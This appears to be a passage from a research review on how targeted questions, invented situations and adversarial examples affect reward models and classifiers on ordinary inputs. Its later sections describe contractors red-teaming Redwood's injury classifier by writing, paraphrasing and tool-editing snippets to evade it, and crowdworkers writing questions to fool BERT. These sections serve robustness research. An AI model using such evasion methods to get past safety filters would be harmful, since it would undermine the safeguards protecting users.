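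Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the choice of questions. In one, Hu and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three tasks, changing it only by restricting the questions to recent behaviour. The original PEBBLE chose clips of actions that the current policy was unlikely to take. With the restriction, the clips matched the policy much better, and the true reward rose considerably.

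The other experiment kept the number of labels fixed but drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer instead of from recent behaviour, and performance fell. This resembles replacing ordinary preference pairs with unusual ones, and it suggests that labels on current behaviour helped the policy more. However, Hu and colleagues drew the replacement questions at random, and a good acquisition function might have found more useful ones among the old clips.

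Misalignment cannot explain why choosing questions by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing them at random in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments. Their policies trained only on fresh behaviour, and Hu and colleagues point out that misalignment does not arise in such methods. A more likely cause is a noisy estimate of uncertainty from only three reward models.

Hu and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to concentrate on current behaviour. Suppose the reward model's average error on the states and actions of the current policy is at most ε. The agent also has to estimate the long-run value of each action from the predicted rewards. Let α be the average error of that estimate. Then

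error in the estimated true value of the policy's actions ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1 in the long-run value. Errors on states the policy never visits do not appear in the bound.

The bound covers only how accurately the agent values its current behaviour. To improve, the agent also has to judge actions it seldom takes, and the reward model may be wrong about those. Because the bound offers little assurance once training changes the agent's behaviour, new questions have to be chosen as that behaviour changes.

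Asking only about current behaviour is less useful when that behaviour is monotonous. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) notes that an agent that has explored little produces similar clips, so a rater's comparisons give it little information. Hu and colleagues saw a similar risk in very small pools, where the two clips in a pair are likely to look alike. QPA relied on the learning algorithm to keep trying new actions, and the part of the algorithm that encourages this was important to QPA's performance.

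### Driving environments that expose a wrong reward

Edge cases were more useful in an experiment where a person corrected the whole reward function instead of comparing two clips. Engineers who write a reward for a self-driving car usually test it on some roads, find one where the car misbehaves, revise the reward and repeat. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a system that looks for informative roads in advance and shows them to the designer.

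The reward in their experiment was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. The system does not assume that the designer's weights are correct. It treats them as evidence about the true weights, using this rule:

P(designer chooses w | true weights w*) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the driving that w produces)

The rule sums the true reward over the environments the designer has considered, and β sets how reliably the designer picks good weights. Under this rule, designers tend to choose weights that work well on the roads they have considered. Weights that produce the same driving on those roads are equally likely to be chosen, even if they produce very different driving elsewhere.

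The system represents its uncertainty with 500 possible sets of weights. At each step it samples 64 environments, estimates how much a new answer from the designer in each one would narrow down the weights, and proposes the environment with the largest expected gain in information. If all the plausible weights produce the same driving on a road, the designer's answer there would add no information. The best candidates tend to be roads where the current reward fails, although the system does not search for failures directly.

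In the test, the car had to merge into the leftmost of three lanes, with two other cars and two traffic cones on the road. He and Dragan compared their system with two alternatives, one that proposed random environments and one that proposed the most difficult ones. They measured difficulty by how close the other cars and the cones were. A simulated designer with known true weights answered the questions over nine rounds.

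He and Dragan then tested the inferred rewards on 500 environments drawn at random from a separate deployment set, where the other cars started closer to the self-driving car. Their system had lower regret than both alternatives (p < 0.05), meaning that the car's driving came closer to the best possible. This is good evidence that rewards learned from questions about edge cases transfer back to ordinary inputs, because the test environments were a random sample of the conditions the car would meet.

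The set-up favoured this result. All environments shared the same six weights, and the simulated designer's true reward was a weighted sum of the six features. The model was therefore well specified, the condition under which edge cases did no lasting harm in the worked example. The system also kept what it had learned from earlier environments, so each edge case added to the earlier evidence instead of replacing it. However, He and Dragan reported the average over all 500 environments, so a large gain on rare roads could hide a small loss on the most typical ones.

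Difficult environments were less useful than they look because many were crowded scenes that resembled one another, and earlier revisions of the reward had probably already dealt with them. One of the most revealing environments was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash. A developer who collects edge cases by searching for inputs that look hard could miss such failures.

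Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution also used the system. Nobody knew the true reward in this study, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the system's proposals led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments. In some of the proposed environments, the car narrowly avoided a collision without committing any of the seven violations. Experts still rated this driving as poor, so a search based on violations alone would have missed these cases.

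He and Dragan's system picked from an existing range of environments, whereas a method called ReQueST invents the situations that it asks about.

### Better uncertainty estimates for neural networks

Choosing questions by expected information requires many plausible versions of the reward model. These are easy to get for a model with six weights but take a lot of computation for a neural network, so most work on larger models instead chose questions on which a few networks disagreed. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, found a way to get many versions of one network with less computation.

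Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a reward model briefly on a small set of labels and records how its parameters change. From these changes it finds 200 directions in which the parameters mostly move, then adjusts the network only along those directions. It keeps a best estimate of the network's position along each direction and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates both after every new label. The method can then draw 100 plausible reward models with little computation because it doesn't have to train each one separately.

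These samples go into an acquisition function called InfoGain:

InfoGain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how unpredictable the rater's answer is, from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The first term is high when the answer is hard to predict. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew which reward model was right.

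InfoGain and disagreement can rank the same two questions in opposite orders. Suppose half of the sampled models give A a 70% chance of beating B, and the other half give it 30%. Disagreement, measured by the models' votes on the winner, is at its maximum of 0.25 because the votes are evenly split. InfoGain is only 0.12 bits, because every model gives both answers a substantial chance. For a second pair, suppose half of the models give A a 99% chance and half give it 59%. All of them vote for A, so disagreement is zero. InfoGain is higher, at 0.21 bits, because an answer of B would be strong evidence against the models that predicted 99%.

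Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF and four other ways of estimating uncertainty, including an ensemble of five networks. They used 12 tasks with recorded behaviour, such as simulated running, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and navigating a maze. They allowed each method 60 questions, which a simulated rater answered with some noise. They then measured how well the reward model predicted preferences on held-out pairs, which tests the reward directly instead of through a policy.

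All five methods did at least as well with InfoGain as with random questions, but disagreement and entropy each gave at least one method worse results than random questions did. The poor results for disagreement in some of the 2017 tasks may therefore be due more to that acquisition function than to targeted feedback in general.

PreferenceEKF matched or beat the other methods in overall accuracy, and it ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. It kept its lead when every method used only five sampled models. But the version that used random questions also matched or beat the other methods, so part of the benefit comes from learning more from each label, whichever questions the algorithm uses.

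The gain in accuracy did not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the actively learned rewards, all the methods produced policies that performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly below those trained on the true reward. For tasks like these, 60 labels may be enough to train a good policy, which leaves little room for better questions to help.

PreferenceEKF assumes that there is one set of preferences to learn, and neither it nor the other methods tested predicted preferences well when the labels came from many different people. Its reward models in the main experiments had only two hidden layers of 64 units. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of today's large language models.

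## Invented situations labelled for a navigating agent

If a robot has never driven into a ditch, no acquisition function can pick a clip of it doing so from recorded behaviour. Waiting for it to happen is expensive and may be dangerous. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed inventing the behaviour and asking a person about it before the robot acts, a method they called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). They tested the resulting reward models both in unfamiliar conditions and in the environment that supplied the ordinary data, which makes this an unusually direct test of transfer back to ordinary inputs.

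### How ReQueST composes a question

ReQueST first learns a simulator from recorded behaviour, which can be random movement or safe demonstrations and needs no reward labels. The simulator has a generative model, which produces starting states, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. ReQueST uses both to create short imaginary trajectories. A user labels each step, and an ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the labels.

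An agent acts in the real environment only once the user is satisfied with the reward model. It chooses actions by model predictive control, which means it simulates many possible courses of action with the dynamics model, starts to carry out the one with the highest predicted reward, then plans again.

In a later study of the method, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the original labels as "good", "unsafe" and "neutral". Such labels put a strange state on the same scale as ordinary ones, which a comparison between two strange clips does not do.

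To compose a question, the system searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the acquisition function, and p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the simulator. Less realistic trajectories have a more negative log p(τ), and λ sets the weight of this term. Since the reward model and the simulator are both neural networks, the system can calculate how a small change to any step would affect the total, and it improves the trajectory by gradient descent.

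Suppose one candidate shows a car passing through a half-formed barrier, with J = 5 and log p = −20, and another shows an ordinary skid, with J = 3 and log p = −5. With λ = 0, the barrier candidate scores higher, 5 to 3. With λ = 0.2, the skid scores higher, 2 to 1. At λ = ∞, the search considers only feasible trajectories, in which each state follows from the previous one under the dynamics model.

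A low λ lets the system find failures that are missing from the recordings, but it may use labels on situations that could never happen. Raising λ keeps the questions close to the recorded data, where labels are easier to give and more likely to matter in use, but the system may then miss rare failures.

ReQueST uses four versions of J and composes separate questions with each. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a post on the AI company DeepMind's website, showed what each version produced in Car Racing, a video game where a car must cover as much road as possible and stay off the grass.

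| J favours | Purpose | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between reward models | To get the most informative labels | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
| High predicted reward | To find behaviour the reward model overrates | Drove down the road and took a bend |
| Low predicted reward | To collect examples of unsafe behaviour | Left the road as quickly as possible |
| Novelty | To explore, whatever the predicted reward | Stayed still |

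These clips came from a fully trained reward model, and the one with high predicted reward shows ordinary driving. Early in training, the same acquisition function would find behaviour for which the reward model predicted too high a reward. As the reward model improves, the clips become more like what a good agent would do, so ReQueST's labels cover both edge cases and ordinary behaviour.

Labelling invented situations with low predicted reward can correct mistakes that normal use would not. An agent that follows a reward model avoids situations the model scores too low, so it never collects the experience that would reveal the error.

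### A trap the training data never reached

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks:

| Task | Training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Digits 5 to 9 | Digits 0 to 4 |
| Navigating a square | Agent starts at the lower left | Agent starts at the upper right, with a trap nearby |
| Car Racing | Usual starting states | The same starting states |

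The baselines used labelled real trajectories from the training environment. One collected trajectories by taking random actions, and the other by taking actions that maximised the reward predicted at the time.

In the navigation task, the agent must reach a goal region near the lower left corner. During training it starts close to the goal and soon reaches it, so it has no reason to visit the far corner, where the trap is. Leike and Reddy report that the baseline reward models missed the trap entirely and also got the extent of the goal region wrong. ReQueST generated positions in and around the trap, and the user's labels marked the trap's edges.

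Reddy and colleagues found that ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, while agents trained with the baselines failed 75% of the time. In Leike and Reddy's charts, the ReQueST agent's crash rate falls to almost zero as the number of labels grows, and its success rate settles between about 60% and 80%. In the remaining 20% to 40% of episodes, the agent avoided the trap but did not reach the goal, so avoiding the trap was easier to learn than the full task. The baselines crash in 70% to 90% of episodes and never succeed.

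ReQueST also did better on the unfamiliar digits, but its image generator had trained on all ten digits, so it could produce a 3 before anyone had labelled one. The baselines received no images of 0 to 4. A generator trained only on 5 to 9 might have produced few recognisable examples of the missing digits. The experiment is therefore a fair model of cases where rare inputs have been recorded but not labelled. It is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has recorded.

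The results come from three random seeds per method, which is enough to establish a gap as wide as the one in the navigation task but not to confirm small differences.

### Back in the training environment

In an appendix, Reddy and colleagues also evaluated the reward models in the training environment, where the real trajectories came from. In this comparison, which is the most relevant to ordinary inputs, ReQueST performed about the same as labelling real trajectories, or worse.

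The two approaches had the same number of labels, so each question about an invented situation replaced one about real behaviour. In the two-slope example, using half the labels elsewhere doubled the error on ordinary pairs. Having fewer ordinary labels could therefore explain a drop of this kind, even if the reward was not distorted.

Missing classes may also have made the baselines look better. A digit model whose labels all show 5 to 9 never learns to answer "3", so it cannot mistake an 8 for a 3, while ReQueST's model has ten possible answers. A random guess is right 20% of the time with five classes and 10% with ten. The missing digits, 0 to 4, lower the baseline's accuracy only when one of them appears.

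Reddy and colleagues compared labels from invented situations with labels from ordinary data, as a replacement for them. Adding invented situations to ordinary data could turn out better.

Another experiment shows that targeted questions can beat random ones even when the random ones are drawn from the same distribution as the test positions. In the navigation task, ReQueST's reward model was more accurate than one trained on labels for positions drawn uniformly from the whole square, even though both were tested on uniformly drawn positions.

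A simpler problem shows how this can happen. Suppose behaviour changes from bad to good at some unknown point on a line. Labelling ten random points narrows the location of the change to about a sixth of the line, on average. Labelling the midpoint of the remaining gap each time narrows it to less than a thousandth after ten labels. Most of those ten points are very close to the change, but their labels determine the right score everywhere else.

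The goal and the trap have boundaries of this sort. A disc whose radius is a tenth of the square's side covers only 3% of the area, so about three of 100 random labels would fall inside it. In the training environment, though, a precise outline of the trap helps little because the agent rarely goes there. The same questions can therefore improve accuracy over the whole square while reducing it along the routes the agent usually takes.

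### Why Car Racing came out differently

In Car Racing, ReQueST outperformed the baselines even though training and test used the same distribution of starting states. Leike and Reddy report that its agent earned a reward of nearly 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. Asking about invented situations thus improved performance under ordinary conditions, which appears to conflict with the result from the training environment.

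One difference between the tasks is how well the real trajectories covered the cases the reward model needed to learn. For the digits, real data from the training environment contained every class that appeared in the training-environment evaluation. The Car Racing data probably had gaps. A car that steers at random soon leaves the road and seldom follows it round a bend, while a car that maximises the output of a reward model early in its training may repeat one kind of mistake. When Reddy and colleagues removed the acquisition functions one at a time, the questions with the lowest predicted reward, which produce clear examples of driving onto the grass, mattered most in Car Racing.

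Such examples are more useful than the car's final behaviour suggests, because the agent plans. Before each move, it scores many imagined futures and carries out only part of one. A good driver rarely touches the grass because the reward model gives low scores to futures that end there. Leaving the road is therefore an ordinary input for the reward model, even though a developer who looked only at the finished agent's behaviour would rarely see it.

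Realism also mattered. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues set λ to infinity, so every drive shown for labelling was possible under the dynamics model. Labels on such drives are likely to be relevant to driving that actually happens. The best λ varied by task in their tests. Any pair of coordinates in the square is a meaningful position, but an arbitrary point in an image model's internal space may decode to a blurred image.

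The measures also differ. In Car Racing, the measure was the reward the agent earned, which can rise even if the reward model gets slightly worse at scoring typical moments on the road. Because the tasks differ in so many ways, we can't tell from the experiments how much each difference contributed.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, handled the realism trade-off in another way. Their method, Sim-OPRL, also asks about behaviour in a learned simulator, but it uses preference pairs. It rates a plan by

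predicted reward − uncertainty about the reward − uncertainty about the simulator

The last term is large where simulators that all fit the recorded data predict different outcomes. The agent therefore gets no reward for plans that look good only because the simulator's predictions are unreliable.

Sim-OPRL also collects only preferences that help to decide which policy is best, ignoring uncertainty about the reward that would not change the decision. Pace and colleagues found that it reached better policies with fewer labels than asking about recorded trajectories did. For labels on recorded trajectories, they also proved a bound on the part of the policy's shortfall that comes from the reward model. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, but it is multiplied by a coverage factor, which is large when the recordings contain little of what the best policy would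 do. In that case, invented behaviour may be closer than the recordings to the finished system's ordinary inputs.

### Whether people can judge the questions

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, which never get tired or confused. In the navigation task, a program can correctly label any position, even an odd one. An invented video frame is harder to label because the game has no true reward for it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, explain that the simulated user for Car Racing was a reward model trained on many expert and random drives. This simulated user could be wrong about a strange frame for the same reason as the model it was used to train.

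People had trouble answering invented questions long before ReQueST. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe how Lang and Baum tried in 1992 to train a neural network on handwritten digits using questions generated by an algorithm. A typical question was about something like a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people answered so inconsistently that the project failed. According to Angluin and colleagues, psychologists had found that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where the boundary of any concept lies.

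This undermines the questions that made the midpoint strategy efficient, because one wrong answer to them confines all later questions to the wrong part of the line. Angluin and colleagues proposed letting the person answer "I don't know" and accepting any answer from the finished model on those inputs. If nobody can tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it hardly matters how the model labels it, as long as the label does not also change the scores of clear 5s and 7s.

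Kazantzidis and colleagues repeated the Car Racing experiment with a real person giving the labels. They compared ReQueST's optimised clips with clips from about five minutes of a person playing the game inside the learned simulator, exploring freely and sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Both sets of clips used the same simulator and the same type of label.

The player's clips led to higher returns than ReQueST's, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.06, from ten test drives for each method's best model). The two methods did not differ in how often the car touched the grass. The player's clips scored 25.64 on a measure of how varied the states in each clip were, and ReQueST's scored 14.38. ReQueST took more than three minutes to compose a 50-step clip, so the 75 clips used to train one of its best models meant four hours of waiting.

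In this game, ReQueST originally outperformed random driving and an agent that followed its current reward model. A person who understands the task is a stronger baseline, because they can supply good driving, deliberate failures and everything in between, all reasonably realistic. Training still requires examples of failure, but these can come from a person instead of an optimiser.

Even the player's clips were often hard to judge. For a later version of the method, two people labelled the same 600 pairs of clips, and both skipped 172 of them (29%) for reasons that included ambiguous behaviour and visual errors made by the simulator. When both people answered, they disagreed on only 2% of pairs where at least one clip showed the car in an unsafe state, compared with 23% of pairs where both clips were safe. Clear failures are easy to recognise even if they are rare, but borderline manoeuvres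 are harder to judge, such as when a car drifts towards the grass and corrects itself.

The borderline labels seem to have affected normal driving. The second person mostly labelled cases at the edge of the road as safe, while the first marked them unsafe or skipped them. The car trained on the second person's labels drove near the edge slightly more often, which Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute to the difference in labels. Its return was not significantly different, and it never drove on the grass.

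They also measured the effect of giving failures more weight than other preferences. Their method, DROPJ, uses a label of 1 when a safe clip is preferred to an unsafe one, but only 0.75 when both clips are safe. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a label of 0.75 gives the lowest loss when the rewards differ by about 1.1, whereas with a label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. DROPJ's car touched the grass significantly less than a car trained with a label of 1 for every preference, but it also earned a significantly lower return. The extra weight on failures changed how the car drove on ordinary stretches of road. It slowed down carefully for bends, which would be welcome in a city but a disadvantage in a race.

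Mistakes about unsafe clips did more damage than mistakes about safe ones. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60% of the answers for pairs in which both clips were safe, DROPJ lost some of its return but still stayed off the grass. Its performance collapsed when more than 15% of the answers involving unsafe clips were wrong. Unsafe clips appeared in about three-quarters of the pairs that at least one person had answered, so the second test did not necessarily involve more wrong labels in total. A wrong answer about safety also pushes the reward further in the wrong direction, because the labels are 0 and 1 for unsafe clips and 0.25 and 0.75 for the rest.

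### Human labellers in three dimensions

In the 2022 follow-up, Rahtz and colleagues applied ReQueST to a more realistic setting. They trained an agent that sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena. In the other, it receives its reward through two red blocks, which it must not touch because moving them changes the reward.

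Paid contractors supplied all the data. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring the arena to train the simulator. For the reward model, a contractor watched simulated clips and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The system then composed another 200, half to maximize predicted reward and half to minimize it. Rahtz and colleagues did not include clips composed for disagreement or novelty.

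Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. With simple labels for good, unsafe and neutral steps, the reward model could learn the task only from those ten, and the agent trained on it barely managed to eat one apple consistently. The drawn curves worked better because they also rewarded getting closer to an apple. Rahtz and colleagues built each training batch with 40% of its frames close to an apple, 30% close to a hazard and 30% close to neither. This gave rare moments extra weight so that they weren't lost among the rest, which is the reverse of importance weighting towards normal use.

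Rahtz and colleagues measured ordinary performance by counting the apples the agent ate and the hazards it touched over hundreds of episodes in the real arena. In the version with the edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement-learning agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but it fell off more than 900 times while learning. Including the contractors' own falls, ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer accidents. In the version with the blocks, the standard agent mostly pushed the blocks around, and only ReQueST learned the task.

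These figures show that a reward model trained partly on optimised questions, with labels from real people, can support competent everyday behaviour. It is unclear whether the optimised questions helped, because Rahtz and colleagues did not train a reward model on the same number of labels from real trajectories, or on 700 random clips. Performance levelled off after about 250 curves, but those came from a mixture of random and optimised clips. A hand-written bonus for eating an apple also contributed to the agent's behaviour, and the agent sometimes exploited it by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

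Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall or a touched block, trained a new simulator and collected new labels, and the resulting agent was about as safe as before. Contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to a hazard, so near misses were enough and no one had to be shown an actual accident. But Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks have no near misses. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it lets go.

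The clips were often blurry, and apples sometimes faded in and out of view. The instructions told contractors to draw a zero if they couldn't tell what was happening, and to treat a partly visible apple as absent if they were unsure. This made the labels more consistent, but it also trained the reward model to give faint apples no reward. When the finished agent plans, it scores frames from the same imperfect simulator, so a real apple may look faint there too. Rahtz and colleagues saw predicted rewards rise and fall as the simulated apples flickered, and they suspected that poor image quality was the main cause of the reward model's mistakes.

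They also found that the reward model's error on held-out labels was a poor guide to the agent's performance. One reason they gave is that the clips came from random actions and from optimisation, so the clips may not have resembled the states the agent would visit in use. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena, which would defeat the purpose of the method where mistakes are dangerous. They thought a small, carefully labelled test set would have been the most principled solution, but building one for all six versions of the arena would have taken too long.

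## An injury detector trained on adversarial stories

Rahtz and colleagues wanted a carefully labelled test set but had no time to build one. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built one for a different task, with labels for 100,033 ordinary examples. They used it to check whether training on adversarial examples had done any harm.

In a project from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to detect physical injuries in fiction. It takes three sentences of a story and a fourth written by a language model, then estimates the probability that the fourth introduces an injury. An injury has to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also count. If the estimate is above a cut-off, the system discards the sentence and the language model writes another.

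This classifier is relevant to reward models because it turns a limited number of human judgements into a score used to decide which outputs a language model may give. It also trains with a logistic loss, as a Bradley–Terry reward model does, and researchers have since trained reward models on adversarial examples too. It is not itself a reward model, because people label one text at a time instead of comparing two, and no policy trains on the score. Like the labels in ReQueST, injury labels put edge cases and ordinary ones on the same scale.

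### Three rounds of attacks

The original training data consisted of 166,210 snippets of fan fiction, each ending in a sentence written by the language model. Injuries are rare in such text, so Ziegler and colleagues searched for passages likely to lead to one. Labellers found an injury in 10% of the training snippets, compared with 2.4% of the test snippets, which came from the stories without this search. Even the baseline classifier had therefore trained on a larger share of injuries than it would encounter in use.

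Contractors then tried to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. They first wrote 1,492 snippets by hand. Next, a language model paraphrased those snippets, and Ziegler and colleagues kept 12,514 versions that the classifier still classified as safe. Finally, contractors produced another 4,904 snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled all the new snippets.

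Ziegler and colleagues compared four classifiers, adding the data from one more round each time. They kept each training set at 166,210 snippets by removing one ordinary snippet at random for each adversarial one they added. The final set included 18,910 adversarial snippets, or 11.4%. Their influence was probably somewhat greater than this share suggests. Training repeated each injurious snippet three to five times because injurious snippets were rare, and this raised the adversarial share to about 15% to 18%.

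About two-thirds of the adversarial snippets contained no injury. Most of these were paraphrases. They may have helped stop the classifier from rejecting everything that looked like an attack.

### Little change on ordinary stories

A filter can use a strict cut-off because the language model can always write another sentence. The final classifier rejected any sentence that it gave more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. Contractors compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones to test whether filtering reduced quality. A 50% preference for the filtered sentences means that it did not.

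| Classifier | Adversarial share of training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Quality after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With handwritten attacks | 0.9% | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases added | 8.4% | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 11.4% | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The classifier became harder to fool. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find an injury that the baseline missed and 26 minutes to find one that the final classifier missed. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, so they mostly exploited existing weaknesses rather than new ones caused by the adversarial data.

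Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had not affected performance on ordinary stories.

### What the ordinary test could have missed

Two or three misses are too few to show a small change in the miss rate. With two misses in 2,447, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If adversarial training had doubled the expected number of misses from two to four, the chance of seeing two or fewer would still be 24%.

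All the misses in the table come from four distinct snippets. Ziegler and colleagues judged only one of them clearly injurious, a mention of a character who had died, and only the final classifier caught it. The other three were ambiguous or indirect. Labellers could answer "Unsure" on the training data, where it counted as an injury, but a misunderstanding with a contractor meant they could not do so on the test set. The test labels may therefore follow a slightly different standard in borderline cases.

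The quality scores are weaker evidence than they seem about whether adversarial training harmed performance on ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues gave each classifier its own cut-off, the lowest that kept quality above 48% with 95% confidence, so quality scores near 49% are largely a product of this procedure. If adversarial training had raised the classifier's scores for all ordinary text, a higher cut-off would have offset the rise. A uniform rise would not matter in a reward model either, since only differences in reward count. But a reward model in policy training has no cut-off to adjust, and it has to rank harmless answers against one another, which this experiment did not test.

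False positives are a more sensitive measure because the test set contains almost 98,000 harmless snippets. The classifier with paraphrases rejected about 2,200 more of them than the baseline, while the final classifier rejected about 1,000 fewer. These differences are too large to come from the choice of test snippets, but they could come from random variation between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues did 25 training runs for each row of the table and kept the one with the lowest miss rate, so the table does not show how much the runs vary.

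The classifiers with more adversarial training did not do noticeably worse on ordinary stories at any of the 20 cut-offs compared. This is the best evidence that the training did not harm accuracy on those stories. At the looser cut-offs, every classifier misses many more injuries, so a difference would be easier to see.

One reason may be that the classifier learned little from the attacks. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), a follow-up post by Ziegler under the username dmz, reports that at a cut-off of 50% the classifier judged over 99% of held-out tool-assisted snippets safe, though labellers had found injuries in about two-thirds of them. The classifier caught such attacks only at very strict cut-offs, where training has to raise a score from perhaps 0.1% to 0.3%. Changes this small are unlikely to affect the scores of ordinary text. A larger model that learned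 more from the same snippets might show more harm or more benefit.

Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the attacks and had become stricter only on text that contained them. It would then resemble the two-slope model, where edge cases determine one parameter and ordinary cases another. This would explain why the adversarial data neither helped nor hurt on ordinary stories. In an informal test, repeating the adversarial snippets three to five more times had almost no effect, much like the weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

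### Adversarial questions in place of ordinary ones

Almost nine-tenths of Ziegler and colleagues' training data was ordinary. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested training on adversarial data alone. They showed crowdworkers short Wikipedia passages and asked them to write five questions about each and highlight the answers in the text. They randomly assigned workers either to write ordinary questions or to try to fool a language model, such as BERT, with a bonus for each question that succeeded.

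For the BERT experiment, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions, with the same number of questions on each passage. The first contained ordinary questions. The second contained a random selection of questions from workers trying to fool BERT, whether or not they had succeeded, and the third contained only questions that had fooled it. The researchers also combined each set with 23,100 examples from an existing dataset. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a model the workers had not tried to fool, gave exactly the right answer.

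| Training data | New ordinary questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 42.9% | 51.0% |
| All adversarial attempts | 72.5% | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Adversarial successes only | 67.9% | 49.2% | 41.4% |
| Existing data alone | 32.7% | 7.3% | 73.5% |
| Existing data + ordinary | 75.0% | 41.5% | 73.0% |
| Existing data + all attempts | 71.1% | 47.6% | 72.8% |
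| Existing data + successes only | 58.3% | 49.5% | 72.6% |

Replacing ordinary questions with successful attacks lowered scores on new ordinary questions by 6.5 percentage points and raised scores on questions that fooled BERT by 6.3. Using all the attempts, including the failed ones, lowered the former by only 1.9 points and raised the latter by 5.1. Most of the loss on ordinary questions therefore came from discarding the failed attempts.

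Those failures were often questions that BERT could answer easily, and discarding them left gaps in the training data. In held-out samples of 1,130 questions each, Kaushik and colleagues found 148 "when" questions among the ordinary questions, 103 among all the adversarial attempts and only 50 among the successful ones. They suggest that workers noticed which kinds of question BERT answered well and stopped asking them.

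Keeping the existing data in training almost eliminated the accuracy loss on the existing dataset, where accuracy was 72.6% after training with successful attacks and 73.0% after training with ordinary questions. But on new ordinary questions, the gap was still almost 17 points. Ordinary training data seem to preserve accuracy mainly on similar inputs, so a developer who keeps old conversations while adding edge cases may still lose accuracy on newer kinds of everyday requests.

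Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on 12 other datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones. Adding successful attacks to the existing data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 47.5% to 38.8%. With ordinary questions added instead, its accuracy was 48.0%. The existing data was all still there in both cases, so RoBERTa probably learned something from the attacks that was wrong for trivia questions.

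The main exception was DROP, a dataset of questions that often require arithmetic. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on it after training on all the adversarial attempts and 24.4% after training on ordinary questions. DROP's creators had also collected their questions adversarially, and the workers who attacked BERT had written more numerical questions than the other workers. Training on edge cases can therefore transfer well to a new dataset with the same kind of difficulty.

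### Twenty rounds of attacks

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that Kaushik and colleagues had stopped too early. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a passage implies a sentence. Crowdworkers wrote sentences about ten passages in 20 rounds of 550 sentences. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round on the sentences the group had written so far.

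For the test, eight researchers wrote about 1,000 sentences without trying to fool a model. During the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written to fool the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

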